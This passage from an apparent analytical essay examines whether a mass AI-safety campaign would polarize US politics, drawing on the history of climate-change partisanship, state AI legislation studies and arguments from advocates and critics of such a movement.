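Voters are about as far apart on policy. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026) reports that 87 per cent of Democrats and 31 per cent of Republicans in a March survey of 3,524 adults wanted the federal government to do more. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that the gap has been at least 51 points throughout the ten years Pew has asked the question.

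### Did the protests come first?

The largest American climate protests came after most of the split, so they cannot have started it. By 2010 the gap in the table had already reached three quarters of its present size. An early national effort, Step It Up, held about 1,400 local rallies on one day in April 2007. In 2011 police arrested more than 1,200 people outside the White House at protests against the Keystone XL oil pipeline, and in 2014 hundreds of thousands marched through New York. The school strikes inspired by the Swedish activist Greta Thunberg followed in 2018 and 2019, along with sit-ins by the Sunrise Movement, an American youth group.

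The protests could still have widened the gap between the parties. In Gallup's polls from 2009 to 2016, an average of 49 per cent of Democrats and 15 per cent of Republicans said they worried a great deal about global warming. Since 2017 the averages have been 69 and 11 per cent, so the gap has grown from 34 points to 58. Democrats account for 20 of those 24 points, and independents' worry rose by 16 points too. If the protests caused these changes, they alarmed many more people than they put off. But Gallup also points to other possible causes, including unusually warm winters and Donald Trump's rise, which may have made Democrats fear for existing climate policies.

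Marches are also only one kind of mass campaign. Environmental groups had large memberships long before 2007, and Gore made his film to win over the general public. A campaign for AI safety might resemble the film more than the pipeline protests. The gap between the parties had grown by 12 points before the film appeared, and it doesn't seem to have grown much faster afterwards, though Guber finds it tempting to conclude that activists such as Gore emboldened the opposition and helped politicize the issue.

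A few surveys can't establish the film's effect. Gallup interviews about 1,000 people per survey, so the figures for each party have a margin of error of several points. Between 2006 and 2010 there was also a change of party control in Congress, a presidential election, a deep recession, the cap-and-trade bill and the publication of climate scientists' leaked emails. The order of events doesn't show which of these mattered most, or how voters would have divided without any of them.

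Climate change therefore gives little support to the claim that mass protest makes an issue partisan. It became partisan before the big protests began, so the risk that AI safety will become partisan even without a campaign is higher. Some of the history even suggests that mass support can limit partisanship. Sociologists who studied Congress in the 1970s thought the surge of public concern around the first Earth Day was keeping party differences small. They expected politicians to return to their parties' usual preferences once the public lost interest, and in Guber's account that is what happened.

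### Signals from Democrats and from Republicans

In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue that Republicans became sceptical of climate change largely in reaction to Democrats. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a quarterly measure of climate scepticism for 2001 to 2014 and a yearly one for 1986 to 2014. They also used software to classify news stories, measuring how often politicians from each party appeared in climate coverage and what position they took. Republican scepticism tended to rise after messages from Democratic politicians became more common in the news.

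Merkley and Stecula tested the same idea in an experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Republicans who learned that Democratic politicians endorsed climate science gave more sceptical answers. This matches Nicholson's finding that an endorsement from the opposing candidate lowers support for a policy.

The Breakthrough Institute's *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization* supports its argument with the mix of messages in the news. At times Democratic politicians appeared in more than half of all climate stories, and at least 90 per cent of their messages supported climate science or climate policy. In 2007 Gore alone featured in nearly a quarter of network television reports on climate change and in more than half of those on Fox News Channel. Republicans appeared less often and sent mixed signals. Under George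 W. Bush, fewer than 20 per cent of their messages cast doubt on the science, yet the partisan gap grew by about 24 points between 2001 and 2008.

The timing evidence has a weakness, because the events that lead politicians to talk about climate change may also affect voters directly. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), a study of speeches in Congress from 1996 to 2015, found that members' statements about climate change responded to news stories and outside events. If Democrats spoke most when a costly bill was pending, Republican voters may have been reacting to the bill rather than to the speeches. The experiment avoids this problem, but it measured the effect of a single exposure in an unrepresentative sample.

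Other researchers put more weight on Republican leaders. In an essay for Gallup (2008), Dunlap argued that ordinary Republicans had followed Republican and conservative leaders in becoming sceptical. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, tested leaders' influence by comparing doubts about climate change with doubts about evolution, another subject on which scientists agree. Conservatives who followed the news closely were more likely to doubt climate change, but following the news made no difference to their doubts about evolution.

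In the 1990s, before the media presented climate change as a partisan issue, attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about it. That pattern later reversed, as Zaller's model predicts when leaders divide. Guber also found party differences in Gallup's polls only among people who thought they understood the issue. These patterns show that political messages mattered, but not whether Republicans were copying their own leaders or rejecting Democratic ones.

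Tesler also ran a national survey experiment, which suggested that Americans would be less sceptical if more Republicans in Congress accepted human-caused warming. McCain's candidacy was a partial test of this. In 2008 Dunlap wondered whether McCain's support for emission limits would influence Republican voters, but by 2010 the share of them who thought warming had begun had fallen from 41 to 29 per cent. McCain had lost by then, and other Republicans were contradicting him, so the fall is weak evidence of how united support from Republican leaders would have affected voters.

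### Industry money and unwelcome remedies

Neither explanation accounts for why Republican leaders turned against climate policy. McCright and Dunlap, in *Defeating Kyoto* (2003), trace this to conservative think tanks, which promoted doubts about climate science in the 1990s and gained influence when Republicans took over Congress. In *Institutionalizing Delay* (2014), Robert Brulle identified 91 organizations that opposed climate action and found that their combined income averaged about $900 million a year between 2003 and 2010. Most of them also worked on other subjects, so only an unknown part of that income went to their work on climate change.

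The Breakthrough Institute doubts that these organizations persuaded the public directly. Opponents of climate science appeared in at most a quarter of news articles on the subject between 1984 and 2014. Industry groups disputed the science in only 16 per cent of their messages, mostly around the time of Kyoto. But a think tank doesn't need to reach voters if it can persuade politicians and primary donors, and the Breakthrough Institute accepts that the campaign may have influenced Republican officeholders. Studies of news coverage also miss messages that spread through churches and other private networks.

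Some Republicans may have doubted climate change because they disliked the proposed solutions. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay call this solution aversion and tested it in experiments published in 2014. In one, participants read a scientific forecast of rising temperatures along with a proposed solution. Among Republicans, 22 per cent accepted that temperatures would rise at least as much as forecast when the solution was government regulation, compared with 55 per cent when it relied on the free market. The solution made little difference to Democrats. The reaction isn't limited to Republicans, though. In a separate experiment, people who favoured gun control played down the danger of violent burglary when the proposed solution was looser gun laws. A Niskanen Center interview with Graham Dixon describes another study in which conservatives became more accepting of climate change after reading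 about free-market solutions.

Solution aversion can't explain the timing by itself, because Republicans already tended to distrust regulation in 1997, when they saw warming much as Democrats did. Perhaps most didn't connect the problem with a remedy until the Kyoto debate and, later, the cap-and-trade bill. Cap and trade was designed as a market mechanism, and Republicans had supported it against acid rain in 1990, so a market-based remedy won't necessarily stay acceptable to them.

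The most plausible account combines these causes. Industry and conservative groups gave Republican politicians reasons to oppose climate policy. Prominent Democrats made it look like a Democratic issue, and few Republicans called for action loudly enough for their voters to notice. The parties were also separating on other subjects during these years, but in Gallup's 2010 data, Guber found wider party differences on the environment than on any of nearly a dozen other national issues, including health care and immigration. Similar divisions had opened over air pollution and the loss of rainforests, so Gore's film about warming is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

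### Countries that divided less

Conservative parties abroad have opposed climate science less often than American Republicans have, but voters in other countries are divided too. In a 2015 Pew survey of 40 countries, people on the left were significantly more likely than people on the right to see climate change as a major threat in the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany and Britain. Guber describes Australia's party divide as one of the deepest. But Tesler found that the United States was the only country where interest in politics significantly predicted both conservatives' doubts about climate change and liberals' belief in it.

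Britain's main parties agreed on climate policy for several years after a mass campaign. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, began campaigning for a climate law in 2005. David Cameron, then the Conservative leader, supported the idea, and Parliament passed the Labour government's Climate Change Act in 2008 with only a handful of votes against. The agreement later weakened, which some observers attribute to spending cuts, the rise of the UK Independence Party and Brexit. In 2025 the Conservative leader Kemi Badenoch promised to repeal the act. In Germany, the main conservative and centre-left parties were governing together when parliament passed a climate law in 2019, and denial of human-caused warming was mostly confined to a smaller party, Alternative for Germany.

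German institutions probably helped. Under proportional representation, large parties often have to govern together, and voters who reject climate policy can support a party of their own. In the United States, the president needs no coalition partner, candidates for Congress must first win primaries in which the most committed partisans have great influence, and campaigns depend heavily on private money. These features help a determined group make its position the whole party's position.

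But Britain's parties reached agreement on climate change under an electoral system that also favours two large parties, and Australia's divided under a parliamentary system with compulsory voting. Australia and Canada are major fossil fuel producers, like the United States, so industry may matter as much as institutions. There are too few countries in this comparison to separate their effects.

AI Impacts' *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship* points out that American environmentalism is also more partisan than it was in the 1980s, and attributes this mainly to the choices and alliances of particular people. American institutions have changed little since then, so they can't have caused the split alone, though they may have made those choices harder to reverse. The same institutions would shape a fight over AI in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies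 are based.

### How closely AI resembles climate change

Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, lists several similarities between the two fields. People in both warn of a point of no return, some expect catastrophe, and political will seems scarcer than technical solutions. Other similarities matter more for party politics. The worst harms lie in the future and would fall on everyone, so no group of voters has a special reason to organize against them. The main remedies are regulations, and many Republicans object on principle to giving federal agencies more power over business. Companies that would bear the cost of these regulations can afford to fight them. If voters hear about AI risk mainly alongside proposals for a new agency or a pause, some who dislike the proposals could come to doubt the risk itself, an effect called solution aversion.

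AI products are much more visible than carbon dioxide. Guber calls climate change a creeping threat, too gradual for most people to notice. Hundreds of millions of people, by contrast, use chatbots and can form their own impressions. An AI accident could also change public opinion within days. Dahlgren thinks the most striking difference is how little anyone understands the effects of very advanced AI. That leaves more room for honest disagreement than climate science does, and it makes doubts about the danger easier to defend.

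The AI industry is also more divided than the fossil fuel industry was. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Coal and oil companies made no comparable declaration in the 1990s. But a company can accept that a danger exists without supporting any particular rule to address it. The Breakthrough Institute notes that many industry groups recognized human-caused warming long ago, and that studies have often confused opposition to a policy with denial of the science.

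Politicians had been dividing over the environment for about a decade before climate change became a public issue. AI safety didn't start with this disadvantage, but it could acquire it through data centres, which use a great deal of electricity and water. In Gallup's March 2026 poll, 46 per cent of Americans worried a great deal about data centres' environmental effects, as UPI (2026) reported. A majority of Democrats worried that much, compared with at most 38 per cent of Republicans. Advocates who join the campaign against data centres on environmental grounds may gain supporters, but they may also extend an existing party divide to AI safety.

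AI is also developing faster. The climate gap took 13 years to grow from nothing to 41 points, which gave politicians in both parties time to change their positions. Party leaders may have to take positions on AI before their voters or donors have settled views. That speed could polarize the parties sooner, or it could leave opponents too little time to build anything like the network of think tanks that fought the Kyoto Protocol.

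Some participants in online discussions of AI safety consider the comparison weak. One argues that most countries treat climate policy as a bipartisan matter, that practical obstacles have slowed it more than polarization has, and that American politics is a poor guide for an international movement. Another replies that polarization in the United States blocked even the discussion of solutions, and that the world could withstand the delay only because clean technology became cheap without much government help. If making AI safe requires government action, the same delay would do more damage. The 2015 Pew survey also shows more division abroad than the first participant suggests. The United States produces roughly an eighth of the world's carbon dioxide emissions but a much larger share of its most advanced AI systems, so other countries could do less to make up for American inaction on AI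 than on climate.

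## How a new policy question acquires a party label

Unlike climate change, AI didn't clearly belong to an existing policy field when it reached American legislatures, so legislators had no settled party position to follow. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines why the parties divided over some state AI bills and not others between 2019 and 2022. It draws on a survey of state legislators and follows bills through hearings and votes.

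### Four triggers

Jacobson and colleagues describe four partisan triggers, features of a bill or the debate around it that can set the parties against each other.

A new policy question can acquire a party label from how people define the problem. Suppose a company uses software to screen job applicants. A legislator can object that rejected applicants never learn why the software turned them down, or that it turns down Black applicants more often than white ones. Few politicians had a party position on unexplained software decisions in 2019, but the parties had argued about racial discrimination for decades.

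Legislators who agree on the problem can still split over the policy tool. A state could require employers to tell applicants about the hiring software they use, or it could create an agency to inspect the software and fine employers. An agency raises the old dispute about the size of government, which a notice mostly avoids.

The groups that take part can also affect whether a question becomes partisan. Members of both parties may listen if computer scientists testify for the screening law, but if civil rights groups support it and business associations oppose it, legislators can tell from the witness list where their party's usual allies stand before reading the bill.

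The last trigger is the established policy field that legislators attach the issue to. Political scientists call such a field a policy subsystem, meaning the legislators, officials, lobbyists and experts who regularly deal with a subject such as policing or insurance, and their usual views of its problems and remedies. Legislators can approach facial recognition as a matter of policing, schools or privacy, and a bill that treats it only as policing brings in the parties' existing disagreements over crime.

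AI fits into many policy fields, so advocates have some choice about where to pursue a measure. Jacobson and colleagues use the term subsystem shopping for choosing the field with the most favourable politics. For example, an advocate might stay in the same legislature but rewrite a policing bill as a bill about privacy in schools. This differs from venue shopping, which means choosing an institution, as when an advocate who loses in Congress turns to the California legislature. Subsystem shopping should work best for new, broad issues, because people have not yet agreed which field they belong to.

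### What state legislators thought before ChatGPT

In December 2021, Jacobson and colleagues invited 7,355 state legislators to take an online survey. By early 2022, 129 legislative offices, about 2 per cent of those invited, had answered from 44 states. The table shows some of the answers, including the share in each party who thought the risks of a particular use of AI outweighed its benefits.

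| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% | 6 points |
| Would support a data privacy law | 70% | 61% | 9 points |
| Government should regulate AI formally | 67% | 38% | 29 points |
| Risks outweigh benefits: self-driving cars | 28% | 31% | 3 points, with Republicans higher |
| Risks outweigh benefits: online recommendations | 53% | 48% | 5 points |
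| Risks outweigh benefits: automation of work | 30% | 18% | 12 points |
| Risks outweigh benefits: police use | 51% | 18% | 33 points |
| Risks outweigh benefits: autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% | 36 points |

Members of both parties worried about AI, and 65 per cent of all respondents wanted to start regulating it immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties disagreed more about what government should do. Most Republicans who did not want formal regulation preferred another form of government oversight, and only 8 per cent of Republicans wanted companies to regulate themselves. Republicans were about 31 points less likely to support giving government more capacity and expertise in AI. The option closest to AI safety was making companies assess the risks of certain AI products. Only 45 per cent chose it, but the parties did not differ significantly.

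Republicans gave much more weight than Democrats to the views of private companies, while Democrats gave more weight to international bodies and the federal government, though the last difference was less clear. Of seven groups to consult, both parties ranked academics second on AI's ethical and social effects and third on security and economic competition.

The question's wording may have widened the partisan gap on predictive policing. Respondents read that civil rights groups and some researchers thought the practice increased arrests in minority neighbourhoods, so the question gave a disputed definition of the problem and mentioned a group that many legislators associate with Democrats. But the question about autonomous weapons mentioned no such group, and the gap there was just as wide.

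The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the parties agreed. The sample contained only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the 6-point gap over ethical risks is consistent with anything from a 10-point Republican lead to a 22-point Democratic one. Legislators who answered may also have been unusually interested in AI. The large gaps over regulation, policing and weapons are harder to attribute to chance.

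### Idaho, Illinois and Colorado

In 2019 Idaho legislators considered a bill on pretrial risk assessment, which uses software to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The original version required proof that the software was free of bias. One representative denied that the software discriminated by nationality. A spokesperson for the state's criminal defence lawyers said that bias in software was theoretical but bias in the existing bail system was real.

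The sponsor, a Republican named Chaney, then changed his argument, stressing that nobody could see how much weight the software gave to each factor. The bill narrowly cleared committee, legislators removed the bias requirement, and the Republican-dominated legislature passed it unanimously. The law opened documents about the software to public inspection, even where companies claimed trade secrets.

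Supporters also moved the debate beyond criminal justice. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. This interested some legislators who had opposed the bill, since it now concerned any software the state might use on its citizens. The head of the bail insurers' trade association was also central to drafting the bill. Risk assessment threatens these companies because courts that use it may release more defendants without bail. Republican legislators tend to listen to business, and here an established business was asking for regulation.

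In Illinois, a 2019 bill required employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. It passed with support from both parties, and two people representing the Chamber of Commerce registered in favour. Two years later, legislators considered an amendment requiring employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires to the state if they relied on AI alone to choose whom to interview in person. The amendment contained no penalties, and a Republican representative defended it as a small burden, but a bloc of Republicans in each chamber voted against it.

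Colorado's two cases are the most revealing because the same legislature considered them a year apart. The 2021 bill required insurers to test their pricing systems for discrimination. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or demanded major changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. In 2022 legislators considered a bill to pause new purchases of facial recognition systems by police and public schools. Six academics supported the bill, and only two witnesses opposed it, one from a security industry association and one from the company Clearview AI. The association of police chiefs favoured a pause until rules were in place. Republicans split, and some who had opposed the insurance bill voted for this one.

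A moratorium on purchases is a stronger measure than self-testing, so strong measures don't necessarily divide the parties. The groups involved and the inclusion of schools may have mattered more. But several triggers changed together, so we can't tell from these cases which one divided the parties. The insurance bill combined a dispute over race with new duties on private business, organized industry opposition and a field in which the parties already disagreed. The facial recognition bill mostly restricted government agencies, which may also be why some Republicans supported it.

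### Why the bipartisan period narrowed

Jacobson and colleagues attribute the early cooperation to choices that legislators and lobbyists made while AI was still hard to classify. Later, they argue, politicians tied AI more firmly to policy areas where the parties already had positions. AI developers, who had lobbied haphazardly in the states, became better organized. Legislators had been willing to defer to academics when worries about AI were vague and its effects unknown, but those worries turned into specific complaints.

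Some of the early agreement was also shallower than it looked, a pattern Jacobson and colleagues call pseudo-consensus. Republicans could accept a notice requirement because it cost little and implied that the state approved of the software, while Democrats could accept it as a step towards stricter rules. The disagreement became visible once Democrats proposed those rules. One Illinois Democrat had feared from the start that notice alone would give employers cover to use discriminatory systems.

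Their own evidence supports only part of this account. In Illinois, support weakened as the proposed duties grew, but the survey and cases end in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. They rely mainly on other researchers' polls and on federal politics for the later narrowing. They also studied only bills that became law, which probably makes the early period look more cooperative than it was. A bill that divided the parties badly enough to fail would be the clearest evidence of a trigger. The cases also concern software that makes decisions about people, such as applicants and defendants, rather than the loss of human control over advanced AI.

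### Party votes on state AI bills

A larger set of votes gives some evidence that AI was becoming more partisan before ChatGPT. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 1,700 individual votes from 32 final votes on AI bills between 2019 and 2022. At first, party mattered less in these votes than in votes on other subjects, but by 2022 it mattered more. With only about eight final votes a year, though, a few party-line votes could account for much of the change.

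On AI bills that protected consumers, the estimated chance of a yes vote was 99.8 per cent for a Democrat and 84 per cent for a Republican. Other AI bills, mostly about economic development, showed no clear party pattern. But Parinandi and colleagues counted protection against discrimination as consumer protection, so the 16-point difference may owe as much to arguments about race as to any general Republican objection to protecting consumers from AI. The figures also overstate support in both parties, because legislative leaders seldom call a final vote on a bill they expect to lose.

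After ChatGPT's release, local officials' opinions moved in the other direction. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Republican support for government regulation of AI rose from 43 to 68 per cent, and Democratic support from 75 to 84 per cent, which halved the partisan gap to 16 points. As among state legislators, party affected officials' views on policy more than their expectations of AI's effects. However, officials risk little by agreeing that government should regulate AI, and local officials don't vote on state laws.

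Counts of bill sponsors give a mixed picture of how partisan AI legislation is. Of the 260 AI measures from the 2025 sessions covered in Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI*, Democrats introduced 173, Republicans introduced 84, and only three were bipartisan. Yet *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) reports that 32 per cent of the AI laws states enacted in 2025 had sponsors from both parties, as did 31 per cent of those enacted in the first half of 2026. The two counts differ partly because most bills fail, and those with support in both parties probably fail less often. The definition of bipartisan also matters, since Babwah Brennen's figures fall to 11 and 7 per cent when only primary sponsors are counted.

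Democrats' greater activity need not mean that Republicans object to AI laws. Brookings' *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* points out that many of the most active states, including California, New York and Illinois, have young populations and high incomes as well as Democratic governments. The parties can also take up the same subject without writing bills together. In 2025 only two states, both Democratic, passed laws on companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. By July 2026, six more states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control had passed these or similar laws. The parties still disagreed about how to regulate the chatbots, with Republicans more often wanting strict age checks and parental oversight.

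Bills against algorithmic discrimination did much worse. Dozens of broad ones failed in 2025, and *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Babwah Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) attributes the retreat partly to the Trump administration's opposition to diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. Jacobson and colleagues would expect this when a bill defines AI's main problem as bias.

The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* finds growing national agreement in the 276 AI laws that states enacted between 2023 and 2025. But only 33 of those laws placed specific duties on the companies that develop or deploy AI, and they came from 12 states, a few of them Republican. Much of the agreement may therefore have been easy to reach, like that among Illinois legislators over notice and consent. Rules for the most advanced models, which matter most for AI safety, have so far progressed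 mainly in Democratic states.

### One testing rule in three versions

Suppose a state senator wants a rule requiring developers to test every powerful AI model before release and send the results to a government office. She can present the rule in at least three ways.

| Version | What the tests look for | Likely witnesses | Main trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Help with weapons or attacks on power grids | Former military officials, AI companies | The established field |
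| Consumer protection | Harm to people who use the model | Consumer groups, business associations | The policy tool |
| Anti-discrimination | Worse treatment of some racial groups | Civil rights groups, employers | The definition of the problem |

The national security version may appeal to Republicans who would reject a general regulator. Republicans could still object if the rule required a large new office. Democrats could worry too, especially if a secretive agency received the test results. In the 2022 survey, they were much more suspicious of AI in policing and weapons, but that survey asked about the government's use of AI, and they might feel differently about testing private companies' models.

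Presenting the rule as consumer protection would raise the familiar question of how far government should regulate business. The votes that Parinandi and colleagues studied suggest that the rule would then lose some Republican support, but by no means all of it. Presenting it as an anti-discrimination measure would probably divide the parties most, as the insurance bill did in Colorado.

The senator can't change the label without changing the rule, because a test for racial bias won't show whether a model can help someone build a weapon. A company that dislikes the national security version can also relabel it a licensing scheme and move the debate back to the size of government. She may have to give something up to keep both parties' support. Idaho's sponsor won a unanimous vote only after legislators dropped the requirement to show that the software was unbiased. For the senator, the equivalent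 would be a law that makes developers publish their test results but lets them release a model that fails.

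## What a mass campaign would add to the risk

A mass campaign could associate AI safety with one party even if its founders never wanted that. Members join for their own reasons and explain the campaign to their friends in their own words, so nobody can choose how it is presented the way a senator can with their own bill.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in detail against a mass campaign in September 2025. He worries mainly that other causes would take over the movement and that AI safety would lose credibility. Only some of his reasons imply that the two parties would end up on opposite sides of the issue.

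### The case against a movement

Leicht expects organizers to recruit people who already dislike AI for other reasons, such as lost jobs, environmental damage, inequality or distrust of technology companies. Years of magazine covers about loss of control have not produced a political following on their own. Recruiting these people is the step most likely to align AI safety with a party, because some of their grievances are already associated with one. The Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition, founded in 2026, has two trade unions and the Pitt Democrats among its members, so a Republican legislator could infer that it leans Democratic.

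People who join over jobs or data centres may then want the movement to work on those issues. Volunteers can block a building permit and see the result, but they have no comparable way to reduce the risk of losing control of AI. Leicht expects the easier causes to take over the movement's demands. Politicians could also answer a vague call for "AI regulation" with laws that do nothing about severe harm. Whether this divides the parties depends on which cause takes over. If it were children's safety, AI safety might get less attention but keep its Republican support.

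A bill from Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, gives some early evidence of how a popular campaign might treat AI safety. In an exchange published with *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, one participant predicts that a popular moratorium would ignore extinction risk and leave out measures such as export controls. Another replies that Sanders's proposed moratorium on data centres would ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries whose laws don't protect humanity from existential risk. But those countries' laws would also have to protect workers and the environment. The bill therefore includes a safety measure, but a Republican who wanted the export ban would have to accept labour and environmental conditions with it.

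Leicht also thinks that a movement's slogans would outlast the usefulness of the policies behind them. A campaign built around a pause at GPT-4's level of ability, or around rules for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, would now be demanding something unworkable. A few experts can change their position quickly, but the members of a large movement may see a new position as a betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design because they could count deaths, but AI safety campaigners have no comparable measure. An apparent victory can also be misleading, for example when a company stops releasing its most advanced models but keeps using them internally.

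An outdated slogan wastes effort but doesn't divide the parties, unless it demands something that one party rejects on principle, such as a powerful new agency. Movements may also adapt better than Leicht expects. He cites the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united very different people around one demand but, he says, could not unite them around another. Yet Nigel Farage, one of its leaders, has since built a new party, Reform UK, on similar complaints about migration and national control.

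A mass campaign could also look like astroturfing, which means presenting an organized and funded effort as spontaneous public feeling. Leicht's main example is the state-law moratorium, the 2025 proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Ninety-nine senators voted to remove it. Leicht credits the vote to public opposition that Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn brought to Washington, and he thinks the opposition worked because senators believed it was genuine. If AI safety donors had spent the previous year organizing conservative populists, the moratorium's supporters could have called the opposition manufactured.

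Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2,500 people call a senator unprompted and she takes each call as a sign that 100 other voters agree, so she infers 250,000 supporters. A funded campaign then persuades another 2,500 people to call, and a newspaper reports on the funding. If she now suspects every caller and counts each as a sign of only 10 voters, she infers 50,000. The campaign has doubled the calls but cut her estimate of support by four fifths. She could check that estimate against opinion polls, but polls are a poor measure of how many people would change their vote over AI.

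Suspicion of this kind can reduce a campaign's support in both parties. The suspicion becomes partisan when the donors or organizers have a reputation for favouring one party.

### Unrelated causes

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* separates the politics that AI safety cannot avoid, such as licences, treaties and controls on computing power, from what it calls "hobby politics", such as campaigners' opinions on immigration or the Middle East. Each of those opinions makes the whole movement somewhat less credible to people who disagree.

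The experiments on party cues make this plausible. A Republican who is undecided about AI audits might hear an advocate attack Republican immigration policy, conclude that she belongs to the other side, and discount what she says about audits. Merkley and Stecula's climate experiment is consistent with this, but it tested politicians with an open party affiliation. Nobody seems to have measured how much an activist's opinions on unrelated issues lead people to discount her main message.

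The essay blames part of the partisan divide over climate on activists who took up every fashionable cause, which confirmed what the fossil fuel industry had told Republicans about them. But most of the split came before the largest climate protests, which weakens this explanation. The essay also blames industry money and remedies that resembled what the left already wanted, and more disciplined activists would have changed neither. It recommends that AI safety organizations take no position on other issues, that their public figures not publicly support other causes, and that the movement recruit champions on both the left and the right.

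One reader objects that the left already wants to restrict AI, while the right talks about beating China mostly to justify going faster, so a strictly bipartisan movement turns away its most willing allies. The essay's author answers that much of the left thinks AI doesn't work, which contradicts the reason for worrying about it, and that Republicans such as Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis have shown real concern. Another reader points out that many people in the field see AI risk and other social problems as results of the same failure to coordinate. That makes the rule hard to apply in a coalition, since a union organizer who joins because of automation, for example, would not consider jobs a side issue.

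### The case for building one anyway

Advocates of a movement reply that private persuasion achieves little without support from voters. Some point to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety plans and undergo audits. Its drafters kept it moderate, but leading AI companies opposed it and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. But Newsom signed a narrower transparency law the next year, so private persuasion still achieved something.

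Alex McCoy, a progressive organizer, told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI in any case and that the organized groups that take part will shape the result. He thinks AI safety can't match the industry's money unless it allies with constituencies that have power of their own. Transformer also cites a 2025 poll in which existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. Leicht starts from the same lack of concern, but it can also be used to argue against him. If few people will organize over loss of control alone, the subject may need other causes to reach the agenda. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, calls these causes "side roads" to the same destination.

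Britain offers evidence for the quiet approach. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI used the argument about extinction to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures publicly. But a public statement commits a politician to much less than a vote on a law, and the same essay argues that the extinction message is the wrong one for mobilizing voters. It also cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, in which reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Individuals can evidently hold both worries at once, but an organization with one lobbyist and one bill still has to choose between them, which is the problem Leicht describes.

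Silence from AI safety advocates would not keep AI out of politics either. jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* (2026) predicts that most people who protest about AI or regulate it will do so to serve political agendas they already had. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) describes an opportunity for candidates of either party to campaign against AI's harms. Leicht himself considers a political fight over jobs inevitable. The industry's super PACs also began spending before there was a mass movement to oppose.

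These points make it more likely that AI safety would polarize even without a campaign. But a badly run national campaign could still set Democrats against Republicans in a local dispute that now unites neighbours from both parties.

A movement can recruit in both parties, at least on a small scale. *The People vs. AI* (Chow and Booth, 2026) describes a gathering of nearly 200 Virginia activists, both Republicans and Democrats, over AI and its data centres. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that some 30 demonstrators at a protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, included Democrats, Republicans and people who disliked both parties. Both groups were concerned largely with data centres, so they are weak evidence that the same mix of people would turn out for a treaty on superintelligence.

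### What radicals do to moderates

In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about extinction from AI. Transformer reports that he had also posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack and forbids its members from doing anything illegal. Leicht fears that the public would blame respectable organizations for acts like this one. Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the help or harm that a movement's more extreme members do to its moderates.

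Extreme tactics usually damage the group that uses them. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments in which harmful or highly disruptive protests made people identify less with the cause. The movements studied included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. Researchers disagree about how far the damage extends beyond that group. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two studies, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, that compared a peaceful rally with a blockade and spray-painting. The blockade turned people against the activists but not against the wider climate movement.

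*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, reports a much larger French experiment that found wider damage. A representative sample of 8,001 people read about a peaceful march, an occupied office building, blocked public transport or damaged infrastructure. The extreme actions reduced support for the protesting group, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. These losses were larger when the action was more extreme.

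Moderate groups sometimes gain from being compared with radicals. Herbert Haines, the sociologist who named the radical flank effect, found this pattern in donations to seven major American civil rights organizations between 1952 and 1970, according to Waging Nonviolence (2022). Donations alone can't show that the radicals caused the gain, because radicals may also become more extreme when moderates are already doing well.

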